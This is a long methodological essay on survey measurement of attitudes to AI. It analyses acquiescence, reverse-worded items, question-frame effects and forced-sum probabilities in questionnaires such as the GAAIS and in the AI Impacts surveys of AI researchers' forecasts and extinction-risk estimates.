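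The cancellation is complete only if the questionnaire has equal numbers of positive and negative statements. The GAAIS has 12 positive and 8 negative statements, so a person who answers 4 throughout would get 12 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 64 instead of the neutral 60. This is one reason to keep its two scores separate, as its designers recommend. If a questionnaire has no reversed statements, nothing cancels. *Attitudes toward smart sports technologies and artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a questionnaire of this kind with 26 statements, on which answering 4 throughout would give 104 instead of the neutral 78.

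### Why the habit stays in the correlations

Reverse-scoring a statement changes only the sign of its correlations with other statements, so the effect of acquiescence remains. As before, c is the part of a correlation due to belief and a is the part due to acquiescence. Two positive statements correlate at c + a, and so do two reversed negative statements, because the habit of agreeing lowers both of their scores. A positive statement and a reversed negative one correlate at c − a, because the habit raises one score and lowers the other.

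Factor analysis uses these correlations, not the total. Because the statements form two groups that correlate more strongly within each group than across them, the analysis produces two factors, whose correlation is (c − a) / (c + a). If c is 0.27 and a is 0.10, the factors correlate at 0.46, even though every respondent in this example has only one attitude to AI. The shared method makes a real shared disposition look like two here, whereas in the imagined survey of nine unrelated beliefs it created the appearance of a general concern that nobody had.

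The values 0.27 and 0.10 are close to what the UK data would require. Several studies also report Cronbach's alpha for each half of the scale and for the whole. Alpha is an index of consistency that depends on the number of statements and how strongly they correlate. Assuming that all statements vary equally, one can use these figures to estimate the correlations within and across the halves. *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.95 for the positive half of the GAAIS and 0.96 for the negative half, but only 0.90 for the whole. A longer scale normally has a higher alpha, so the lower figure implies that the halves were almost unrelated. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes and Time Management Among Undergraduate Nursing Students* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Turkish sample.

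| Questionnaire and sample | Average r within halves | Average r across halves, after reversal | Acquiescence (a) needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTARI-12, US online workers | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| GAAIS, UK adults | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GAAIS, Hungarian universities | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| GAAIS, Turkish nursing students | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| GAAIS, Chinese nurses | 0.65 | −0.01 | 0.33 |

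The wording effect is only slightly smaller in the ATTARI-12 than in the UK data for the GAAIS. The ATTARI-12 looks more like a measure of a single attitude mainly because its statements have more in common, with a c of about 0.53 compared with 0.27 in the UK GAAIS data.

The first three values of a are higher than the estimate of 0.03 for Field's experts but within the range of 0.05 to 0.13 suggested by the experiments with opposite wordings. Acquiescence could therefore explain much of the split in those samples. It explains the nurses' results poorly, because a habit of agreeing would have to account for a third of the variance in every answer. A second survey of Chinese nurses, *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses* (2026), used a 15-statement version and implies almost the same value, 0.31, so the result is probably not peculiar to one sample.

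### Missed negations and careless answers

Some respondents answer a reversed statement as if it were worded in the same direction as the others. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025) lists lack of motivation or effort as one cause, for example when a reader overlooks the word "not". The difficulty also depends on the reader's position. In an example from *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* (2013), a tired person can easily answer "I am tired" but has to work out that answering "I am fit" requires a denial. By the same logic, AI enthusiasts would have trouble more often with negative statements about AI, and people worried about AI would have trouble more often with positive ones.

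When a small share of respondents answer reverse-keyed items carelessly, a scale that measures one attitude can appear to measure more than one. *More than just noise* (2026) describes simulations in which 10% of respondents answered these items carelessly. Standard tests rejected the correct one-factor model, and spurious method factors appeared.

Suppose a share p of respondents misread every reversed statement, and that attitudes are neutral on average. The reversed scores of those respondents then have the wrong sign, and the correlation between the two factors falls from 1 to 1 − 2p. If 10% misread, the correlation is 0.8, which is low enough to make a one-factor model fail. A correlation of 0.49 would require about a quarter of respondents to misread, and a correlation of zero would require half. If most people lean the same way on AI, somewhat fewer errors would lower the correlation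 by the same amount.

A quarter seems too high for the UK sample, in which only two people failed most of the attention checks. Stein and colleagues excluded 111 of their 601 participants, mostly for rushing or for failing to describe the study correctly, and still found a clear wording factor. Screening is imperfect, but carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation in either study.

Carelessness could matter more for the nurses. The original GAAIS mixes positive and negative statements in a random order, whereas the Turkish version numbers the positive ones 1 to 12 and the negative ones 13 to 20. If students saw them in that order, they read twelve positive statements before the first negative one, and anyone who had been ticking the same column could easily have missed the change. Han and colleagues attribute carelessness mainly to circumstances such as fatigue and difficult questions,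 but treat acquiescence as a lasting tendency. The same person might therefore misread statements at the end of a shift and answer them correctly on another day.

### Statements that are not opposites

A careful respondent with no response style can still agree with both a positive and a negative statement about AI if both are true. For example, "AI will help" and "AI will harm" do not contradict each other. In the UK sample, the average answer on the five-point scale was 4.28 for the statement that AI has many beneficial applications and 3.33 for the statement that people use it to spy on others. Someone who admires medical AI and reads about surveillance should agree with both statements.

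Some negative statements may measure a different attitude from the rest. "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" loaded at 0.31 on the negative factor in the UK and only 0.13 in Hungary, while "sinister" loaded at about 0.85 in both countries. People who fear that AI will take control may think it makes few errors. A survey on AI risk that counted both this fear and the belief that AI makes many errors as "negative" would be adding up opposite views of how capable AI is.

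Arees and colleagues dropped this statement and three others that fitted badly: that organisations use AI unethically, that AI can do impressive things, and that it would outperform employees in many routine jobs. Both supporters and critics of AI could accept all four. Even without them, the two factors correlated at only 0.48, so a few badly chosen statements don't explain the split.

### Ambivalence or an artefact of wording

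Schepman and Rodway defend the two factors as a sign of real ambivalence. Arees and colleagues agree, citing a 2024 national survey in Spain in which 49.8% named more efficient processes as an advantage of AI and 42.4% were concerned about the security of personal data. These figures show that both views are common, but different people could hold them. Ambivalence also does not by itself produce two factors. If all respondents agreed on how exciting and how sinister AI is, there would be no differences between them to correlate. Two factors appear only if people's excitement varies partly independently of their fear.

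Researchers have looked for such independence by comparing the two halves with other questionnaires. In the UK study, the positive half of the GAAIS correlated at 0.42 and 0.58 with the two favourable parts of a questionnaire about technology in general, but only at 0.23 and 0.20 with its two unfavourable parts. The negative half correlated at 0.15 and 0.22 with the favourable parts and at 0.35 with each of the unfavourable parts. Schepman and Rodway took this pattern as evidence that the halves measure different things. But a single attitude plus acquiescence would also produce it, because a habit of agreeing strengthens correlations between parts worded in the same direction and weakens correlations between parts worded in opposite directions.

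The Hungarian data are more informative. Among the 260 people who reported how often they used AI, frequency of use correlated at 0.48 with positive attitudes and at −0.14 with negative ones. The answers to the question about use ranged from "never" to "daily", so a habit of agreeing should not affect them. People who find AI useful may use it despite their fears about it, which would support the idea that positive and negative attitudes are separate. A preference for high numbers on any scale could also contribute, since it would raise both correlations.

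Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, started from 96 statements and concluded that positive and negative attitudes are distinct. When they analysed all the statements together and repeatedly deleted the worst-fitting ones, only 14 remained, all positive. They then built separate positive and negative scales of eight statements each, which correlated at only 0.29 after one was reverse-scored. The answer options ran from "not agree at all" to "completely agree", so they measured only degrees of agreement. A person who is indifferent to AI can therefore give the lowest answer to both kinds of statement, which makes the two attitudes look more independent than they are. Both scores also rose slightly with depression, anxiety and stress. A tendency to choose higher answers would explain both increases, whereas it is hard to see why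 distress would make people both fonder of AI and more hostile to it.

Changing the wording is a more direct test. Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016) did this in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, using an 18-statement questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking. They wrote versions that ranged from no reversed statements to all reversed, and compared plain negations with statements of the opposite. Both the number and the type of reversed statements changed the factor structure. Wording can therefore produce part of such a split, but this experiment cannot show how large that part is for attitudes to AI, where many people have good reasons for mixed feelings.

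The GAAIS result probably reflects both acquiescence and a real difference between excitement and fear. Acquiescence of the size found elsewhere would noticeably lower the correlation between the two halves of the scale, and the link with AI use suggests that the two attitudes also differ in substance. If so, the correlation of 0.49 underestimates how closely they are related, though the true value need not be close to 1.

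### Writing a reversed statement

Some methodologists advise against reversed statements because of these problems. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversed statements produce two factors, and that researchers then debate whether the factors mean anything. But without reversed statements, nobody can detect acquiescence, as with the F-scale, whose items were all worded in the same direction.

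*Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* follows advice from the survey researchers Weijters and Baumgartner to include reversed statements but not to make them by inserting a negation. It recommends removing "My life has no clear purpose", which only negates another statement in the questionnaire. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (2025) also warns that simple negations confuse readers and are not exact opposites of the original statements.

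Take the statement "People will probably lose control of an advanced AI system before 2100". Three candidates for its reversal show the difficulties:

| Candidate | Problem |
|---|---|
| "People will probably not lose control of an advanced AI system before 2100" | A hurried reader can miss "not" |
| "Advanced AI will probably bring great benefits before 2100" | A person can consistently agree with both statements |
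| "People will probably keep every advanced AI system under control until 2100" | Few, if the reader notices "every" |

The third candidate concerns the same event and period, and it contains no negation. Either people lose control of at least one system or they keep control of them all, so nobody can consistently think both outcomes are probable. Someone who considers them equally likely can choose the middle of the scale. Agreement with both statements would suggest acquiescence or careless reading.

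Weijters and Baumgartner also value reversed statements because they can cover more of the subject, but this conflicts with the aim of exact opposition. A statement about benefits adds information that the statement about keeping control does not, but it can't reveal acquiescence, because someone may sincerely agree with both it and the original statement. A questionnaire meant to cover more of the subject and also detect acquiescence needs some broader statements and some exact opposites, and the researcher has to classify them before seeing the correlations.

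## Fixed years or fixed probabilities: the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Acquiescence is hard to separate from belief partly because researchers cannot assign it to respondents, as they can a question frame. In its surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has randomly assigned respondents one of two ways of being asked when AI will reach a milestone. This makes it possible to measure how the frame affects the answers and to calculate how that effect changes correlations.

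### The survey and its two frames

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the survey AI Impacts ran in October 2023. They emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Earlier rounds took place in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists the results as still to come. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but that result concerns policy, not dates. The 2023 forecasts are too old to represent current expert opinion, but they still show how much researchers' answers depend on how the question is asked.

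Half of the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years frame). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities frame). Each respondent kept the same frame throughout to avoid confusion.

Either frame produces three pairs of a year and a probability for each person. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs to get a probability for every future year, then averaged the curves. A group's 50% date is the year its average curve reaches 50%.

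The most prominent milestone was high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 50% date was 34 years away among the 837 people given fixed years and 17 years away among the 875 given fixed probabilities. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so the difference almost certainly comes from how the question was framed. This 17-year difference is larger than the change over time that drew the most attention, a 13-year shift in the combined 50% date from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round.

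### How pooling the frames links unrelated dates

Each respondent gave dates for four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and some also gave dates for several occupations. Each person gave all their dates in the same frame, so in the pooled data the dates for laundry and novels would correlate even if opinions about the two were unrelated.

The size of this effect depends on two quantities. Let s be the standard deviation of the answers within each frame, and d half the distance between the averages of the two frames. If the frames have equal numbers of people and affect both questions equally, the variance of each answer in the pooled data is s² + d². The frame also adds d² to the covariance of the two answers, the measure of how far they vary together. Dividing covariance by variance gives:

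pooled r = (within-frame r × s² + d²) / (s² + d²)

Estimates of how many years something will take are easier to analyse as logarithms, because a doubling is then the same distance everywhere on the scale. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so if asking about fixed years doubles every estimate, d is half of that, about 0.35, and d² is about 0.12.

The value of s depends on how much people with the same frame disagree. Suppose a typical answer is 24 years. If s is 1, about two thirds of the answers lie between 9 and 65 years. If s is 0.5, two thirds lie between 15 and 40 years.

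| Within-frame r | Pooled r if s = 1 | Pooled r if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The distortion is greater when researchers agree more, because the frame then accounts for more of the remaining variation. With s at 0.5, a real correlation of −0.30 appears positive. Strong positive correlations change little.

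In the measurement model, the frame is a shared method that accounts for 11% of the variance in each answer if s is 1 and 32% if s is 0.5. If s is 0.5, the first principal component of six unrelated dates would capture about 44% of the variance, but it would mostly reflect which version of the questionnaire each person received.

These figures are illustrative. The 34 and 17 years come from averaged curves, not from typical individual answers, and the frame may not double every date. Its effect could be smaller for tasks that most people expect within a few years. The frames also differ slightly between questions. The question about high-level machine intelligence offered 40 years instead of 50 as its last date, a mistake that AI Impacts kept for consistency with earlier rounds. If the frame affects two questions by different amounts, the d² in the numerator becomes the product of the two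 half-gaps, and the denominator uses each question's own variance.

The answer "never" creates another difficulty. Some people who were asked for a number of years wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. This hardly affects their averages of probability curves, because such a person adds almost no probability within the next century. But in a correlation, even on a logarithmic scale, a handful of people who wrote "never" for two milestones could outweigh everyone else. Only people in the fixed-probabilities frame were asked for a number of years, so the distortion would affect just one half of the sample. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the answers, would reduce it.

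### How the frame weakens links between timing and risk

People who expect powerful AI soon may also consider it more dangerous, and the survey data could show whether they do. Here, pooling the frames has the opposite effect. AI Impacts assigned the wording of its extinction question separately from the timing frame, and AI Impacts confirms that the random assignments were otherwise unrelated to each other. If the timing frame has no effect on the risk answers, it makes the dates vary more but adds nothing that dates and risks share. The half-gap for the risk question is then zero, and the formula becomes:

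pooled r = within-frame r × s / √(s² + d²)

Under the same assumptions, pooling multiplies the correlation by 0.94 if s is 1 and by 0.82 if s is 0.5. Suppose the correlation between years until high-level machine intelligence and the probability of extinction is −0.30 within each frame, so that people who expect it sooner tend to see more risk. The correlation in the pooled data would be −0.28 if s is 1 and −0.25 if s is 0.5.

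An analyst who ignored the frames would therefore overestimate how strongly timing forecasts correlate with each other and underestimate how strongly they correlate with forecasts of risk. The forecasts would seem to reflect two separate sets of opinions, one about speed and one about danger, much as acquiescence can make a single attitude to AI look like separate positive and negative attitudes.

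Calculating each correlation within each frame and averaging the two results removes both problems. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers and a record of the questions, so this requires no new survey.

Separating the frames does not remove respondents' habits, but it can help detect a preference for large percentages. With fixed years, the timing and extinction answers are both percentages, so a person who favours large ones will seem to expect AI early and to think extinction likely. With fixed probabilities, the timing answer is a number of years, so there is no obvious way for this habit to link the two answers. If the habit contributes to the link between timing and risk, that link should be stronger among respondents given fixed years.

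The two frames also allow a check on the assumption that timing questions don't affect answers about risk. If the fixed-probabilities frame convinces people that powerful AI is closer, and they infer greater danger from that, they should give higher probabilities of extinction than people who got fixed years. Because the frames were assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups would be a sign that people infer one belief from the other. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. People might not reason from timing to risk, or the frame might change the dates they write down without changing what they expect.

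### All tasks and all occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks produced an even larger gap than changing the timing frame. Some respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for machines that can do every task. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds of the survey.

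Grace and colleagues call this surprising. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Researchers' estimates of progress in their own areas fit the earlier date, the one for tasks, better. Respondents said how long they had worked in an area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the field had covered in that time. Extrapolating those rates gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

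The survey defined the earlier milestone as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, describes it as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is far less demanding. That description makes the gap look less puzzling than it is, because it would be no surprise if the easier milestone came decades before the automation of all labour.

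The gap is a wording effect if both questions describe the same event. Grace and colleagues don't know whether they do, and point to two other differences. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so people who expect such disruption might give later dates for occupations. The question about full automation also came at the end of a sequence, after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

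The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) adds two possibilities from interviews in which the team tested the questions. People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may also think full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

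Changes between rounds give some support to the explanation based on the sequence. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the average 50% date for full automation, after trimming extreme answers, came about 38 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The date for the last occupation came about 32 years closer, and the date for all tasks only about 12. Respondents may well have thought of the hardest occupation to automate and used its date as a guide to full automation. That would be sensible, since all occupations are automatable only once the last one is. A question about "every task" doesn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task.

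Within the sequence, dates for the last occupation and for full automation should correlate strongly because one nearly implies the other. The correlation would show that respondents understood the questions, but it would be weak evidence of a general outlook on AI progress.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

The extinction question is a better test of the effect of wording, because its versions differ by only a few words. Each respondent who received it saw one of three versions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause or period they specified.

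| Cause and period | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The median for loss of control is twice as high as the other two, but this exaggerates the difference. Many people give round answers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. The share answering 10% or more rose from 47% with the first wording to 51% with the second, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

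Based on the published means and standard deviations, the differences between the three wordings account for about 0.6% of the variance in the pooled extinction answers, compared with 11% or 32% for the timing frame in the calculations above. Pooling the three wordings would therefore weaken a correlation between extinction and any other forecast by less than 1%. This is evidence against large wording effects among AI researchers, at least when the answer remains a percentage. The comparison does not cover other number formats, such as odds of "1 in X".

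Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave the higher mean, and the remaining difference of 3.2 percentage points is more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific story to be more likely than the broader category that contains it, perhaps because the story is easier to imagine. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version.

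The mean was slightly lower with the time limit, as it should be, since a catastrophe within 100 years cannot be more likely than one at any time. But the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, it implies that respondents placed nearly all of the danger within the next century, or that many of them hardly considered the period at all.

### Whether the questions presuppose a threat

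Answers to three similar wordings can agree even if the wordings share a bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "existential-risk perspective" and that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complains that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

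Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts also argues that the questionnaire focuses less on extinction than critics suppose. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

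These replies deal well with the suspicion that worried researchers were much more likely to take part, but less well with Dietterich's main point. A person who has never thought about AI and extinction may be the most likely to take a hint from the question, and could write 5% to avoid dismissing a possibility that the people running the survey seem to take seriously. The similarity of the three wordings doesn't help, because all three mention extinction. The same data allow a partial test of Van Erven's complaint. The second wording names a mechanism, loss of control, and the answers to it were higher, so vagueness alone probably did not inflate the answers.

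The objection matters less for correlations than for averages, unless some people are more suggestible than others and would therefore give higher answers to every question about catastrophe. The random split in the questionnaire offers a way to check whether context influences people. If it does, those who first read about misinformation and inequality should answer the extinction question differently from those who did not.

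### Which timing frame is more accurate

A large frame effect does not show which frame distorts people's beliefs. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint that they do not know which frame is more accurate, and they weight both equally in the combined forecasts. Equal weighting is reasonable for an average, but it does not solve the problem for correlations.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues conclude in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* that fixed probabilities identify good forecasters more reliably than fixed ranges do. In their experiment, 1,147 people made forecasts on topics other than AI, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, participants divided 100% among fixed ranges of values, which resembles the fixed-years frame. In the other, they gave the values that matched fixed probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. People's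 accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the fifth at 0.58 with fixed probabilities, but at only 0.26 with fixed ranges.

That result concerns differences in skill between people, and a format can rank forecasters consistently even if it makes all of them too optimistic. Part of the consistency may also be a method effect. Some participants given fixed probabilities put their values in the wrong order, which suggests they misunderstood the format. Anyone who misunderstands it every time will score badly every time, whatever they know about the world, and this raises the correlation between surveys. The fixed-years format can also be misunderstood. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 67 people whose probabilities added up to 100%, apparently because these respondents had treated the three periods as alternatives, although anything feasible within 10 years is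 also feasible within 20.

Events since 2023 provide more direct evidence, though they do not test the two frames. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. AI experts did better than the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events), but they too expected slower progress than occurred. If the researchers in the AI Impacts survey made the same mistake, the earlier dates from the fixed-probabilities frame were probably closer to the truth. However, their answers about human-level performance extend decades ahead, and fast early progress does not guarantee that AI will master the last tasks by the earlier dates.

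## Rating grids and probabilities that must add to 100%

In a rating grid, a respondent can choose a high answer in every row, so habits of answering high or low tend to create positive correlations between rows. When probabilities must add to 100%, a higher answer for one option leaves less for the others, so the correlations between options are negative on average, whatever people believe. The 2023 AI Impacts survey used both formats. The same researchers could therefore seem to have one broad worry in one part of the questionnaire and competing expectations in another.

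### Stretching the scale

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian control of populations and 71% for worsening inequality. A majority chose one of these two answers for six of the scenarios, and more than 30% did so for every scenario.

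The published results don't include correlations between the rows, but it is possible to calculate how much extreme responding could add to them. Suppose each person's opinion of a scenario is a distance above or below the midpoint of the scale, and the person multiplies all these distances by a personal stretch factor:

answer = midpoint + stretch × opinion

If opinions on two scenarios are unrelated to each other and to the stretch, then:

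covariance of the answers = variance of the stretch × average opinion on scenario 1 × average opinion on scenario 2

The covariance is positive when both average opinions lie on the same side of the midpoint, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If either average is at the midpoint, the covariance is zero, because stretching pushes answers to that question up as much as down.

For example, suppose everyone is either worried (+1) or unworried (−1) about each scenario. On a five-point scale, half of the respondents answer 4 if worried and 2 if unworried (a stretch of 1), and the other half answer 5 or 1 (a stretch of 2). The variance of the stretch is 0.25. If 90% are worried about each scenario, the average opinion is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the covariance between two answers is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each answer has a variance of 1.06, so the correlation is 0.15.

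| Worried about scenario 1 | Worried about scenario 2 | Correlation from extreme responding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.15 |

The effect grows as people agree more, because differences in style then make up a larger share of the variation in their answers. If everyone were worried about both scenarios, their answers would differ only in style and the correlation would be 1.

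Few scenarios in the AI Impacts grid come close to such agreement. If only "substantial" and "extreme" count as worried, the same mix of styles gives a correlation of 0.07 between false information and manipulation of public opinion, and 0.02 between authoritarian control and inequality. Between false information and a scenario that worried 35% of respondents, the correlation would be −0.03. Extreme responding alone is therefore unlikely to make answers across the grid look as if they reflect a single general concern about AI.

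A preference for strong words is a more serious possibility. The scale measures degrees of concern, so its lowest answer means no worry rather than an opposite view, and its middle may have no special meaning. Someone who uses "extreme" loosely would give higher answers in every row, including the rows that worry few people, and so would someone who is generally pessimistic. A positive correlation between common and rare worries would be evidence against extreme responding, but it would not show whether loose wording or pessimism was the cause.

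Respondents may also differ in what they mean by concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might deserve concern because it is especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. People who think mainly of severity might rate engineered viruses and authoritarian control highly, while those who think mainly of likelihood might rate deepfakes higher. If each person uses one interpretation throughout the grid, ratings of the severe scenarios will correlate even if opinions about each one's severity and likelihood are unrelated.

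### The same answer in every row

Some respondents tick the same column in every row, which survey researchers call straightlining. This creates correlation between rows even when the average answer is at the midpoint. If a share q of respondents straightline, and their answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's, two otherwise unrelated rows correlate at q. With 10% straightlining, all 55 pairs among the eleven scenarios correlate at 0.10. The first principal component then has an eigenvalue of 10 × 0.10 + 1 = 2.0 and accounts for 18% of the variance, about twice as much as any other.

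The published percentages set only a loose upper limit on straightlining (giving the same answer throughout). Since 86% of respondents chose one of the top two answers for false information and no more than half did so for the seventh-ranked scenario, at least 36% must have rated the two differently. Up to 64% could therefore have straightlined.

A researcher who gives all eleven scenarios the same rating may be answering carelessly or may really consider each one worth substantial concern. Adding a row about something almost everyone considers harmless would help separate the two cases, because a respondent who rated that row "extreme" along with all the others probably wasn't reading.

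### Why probabilities compete

When probabilities must total 100%, their sum is the same for everyone and has no variance. The variance of a sum consists of the variances of its parts plus the covariances between them. With k options that vary equally:

k × variance + k(k − 1) × average covariance = 0

average r = −1 / (k − 1)

When probabilities must add to 100%, the average correlation between them is −1 for two options, −0.5 for three and −0.25 for five. A correlation of −0.5 between two of three scenarios is therefore not evidence that people see them as rivals for any reason other than that only one can happen. A correlation of zero is higher than the format alone would produce.

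Because the probabilities given to the options must add to 100%, their covariances with any outside forecast must add to zero. If people who give more probability to rapid AI progress also give higher probabilities of extinction, at least one of the other progress options must correlate negatively with the extinction forecasts. An analyst who reports both correlations as separate findings may be counting one finding twice.

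### High stakes or an even spread

In the AI Impacts survey, 2,704 people divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. Of these, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Grace and colleagues conclude that respondents' views are too complex for a single axis from optimism to pessimism. Among the 68% who considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of those who considered bad outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

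These answers could reflect a belief that AI is high-stakes, meaning that it will probably turn out either very well or very badly. But a habit of spreading probability evenly would produce some of the same pattern. In the table below, the first three people hold identical beliefs. The first reports them exactly, the second goes halfway towards an even spread, and the third gives every option 20%. The fourth believes AI is high-stakes.

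| Respondent | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports belief exactly | 10% | 45% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Halfway to an even spread | 15% | 32.5% | 20% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Even spread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| High-stakes belief | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

Among the first three, the two extremes have a correlation of 1. If everyone holds the same beliefs and differs only in how far they move towards an even spread, the covariance of two options is the variance of that movement times the product of the options' differences from 20%. This resembles the formula for extreme responding, with the even share of 20% in place of the midpoint. Two options that people consider unlikely therefore rise together, while the options they consider likely fall.

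The actual answers are compatible with this effect. Grace and colleagues give medians for seven overlapping groups, such as academics and people educated in Asia. In every group, the median for "neutral" was exactly the even share of 20%, though 20% is also a convenient round number. The medians for "extremely bad" (5% in every group) and "extremely good" (10% to 15%) were below the even share, while those for "good on balance" (25% to 30%) were above it. The survey software apparently did not let respondents skip this question, so people with no opinion had to write something, and an even spread is an easy choice.

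The probability given to the neutral option can help distinguish the two explanations. A habit of spreading probability evenly across the five options pulls it towards 20%, whereas a belief that the stakes are high lowers it. The habit also can't push an extreme option above 20%, so it can't explain answers that give 30% to each extreme.

A second check uses the separate question about extinction, which each respondent answered in one of three wordings. That answer did not have to add to 100% with any other. If people who give more to "extremely good" also give higher answers to the extinction question, an even spread cannot explain it, although a general preference for large percentages still could. Both checks can be done with the published answers.

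People who have thought hard about the question should be less likely to spread their answers across the options out of indecision, but the results for them are inconsistent. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 15% to "extremely good", compared with 10% among those who had thought little. Both groups gave a median of 5% to "extremely bad". However, another table reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to "extremely bad", which is impossible if their median was 5%.

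The table probably has two figures swapped. If 71% belongs to "extremely good" and the 41% printed there belongs to "extremely bad", the conflict disappears, provided that the table also counts answers of exactly 10%. People who had thought more would then have given somewhat higher probabilities to both extremes (71% against 68% for the good one, and 41% against 34% for the bad one). This would be modest evidence that some researchers really see AI as high-stakes.

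### How the list affects the answers

An even share depends on how many options the questionnaire lists. People start near an equal division among the listed options and don't adjust far enough, so their answers also depend on the list. Psychologists call this partition dependence. If AI Impacts had split "extremely bad" into "extinction" and "permanent disempowerment", the list would have had six options, two of them extremely bad. The halfway respondent in the table, with the same beliefs, would then have given these two a total of 19.2% instead of 12.5%.

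Listing alternatives may also lower an answer by reminding people of them. In 2023, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in the five-option question, but 16.2% in a direct question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. Only the five-option question assumed that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, so if anything the direct question should have produced the lower figure. But the two questions also differ in wording, and the gap was much smaller in 2022, at 14% against 15.7%. Grace and colleagues emphasise that the medians were similar, at 5% for both questions in 2023.

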